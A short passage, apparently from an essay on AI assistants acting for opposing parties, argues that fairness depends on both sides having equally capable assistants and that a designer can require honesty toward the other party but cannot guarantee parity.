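Courts rely on a similar balance when each side has a lawyer, and so does Fisher and colleagues' idea of neutrality through diversity. The balance depends on both sides having equally good help. If Ben can afford a better assistant and Ana's chance falls to 40 percent, the two assistants together set her back by 10 percentage points. A designer who builds only Ben's assistant can require it to be honest with Ana, but can't ensure that she has an equally good one.
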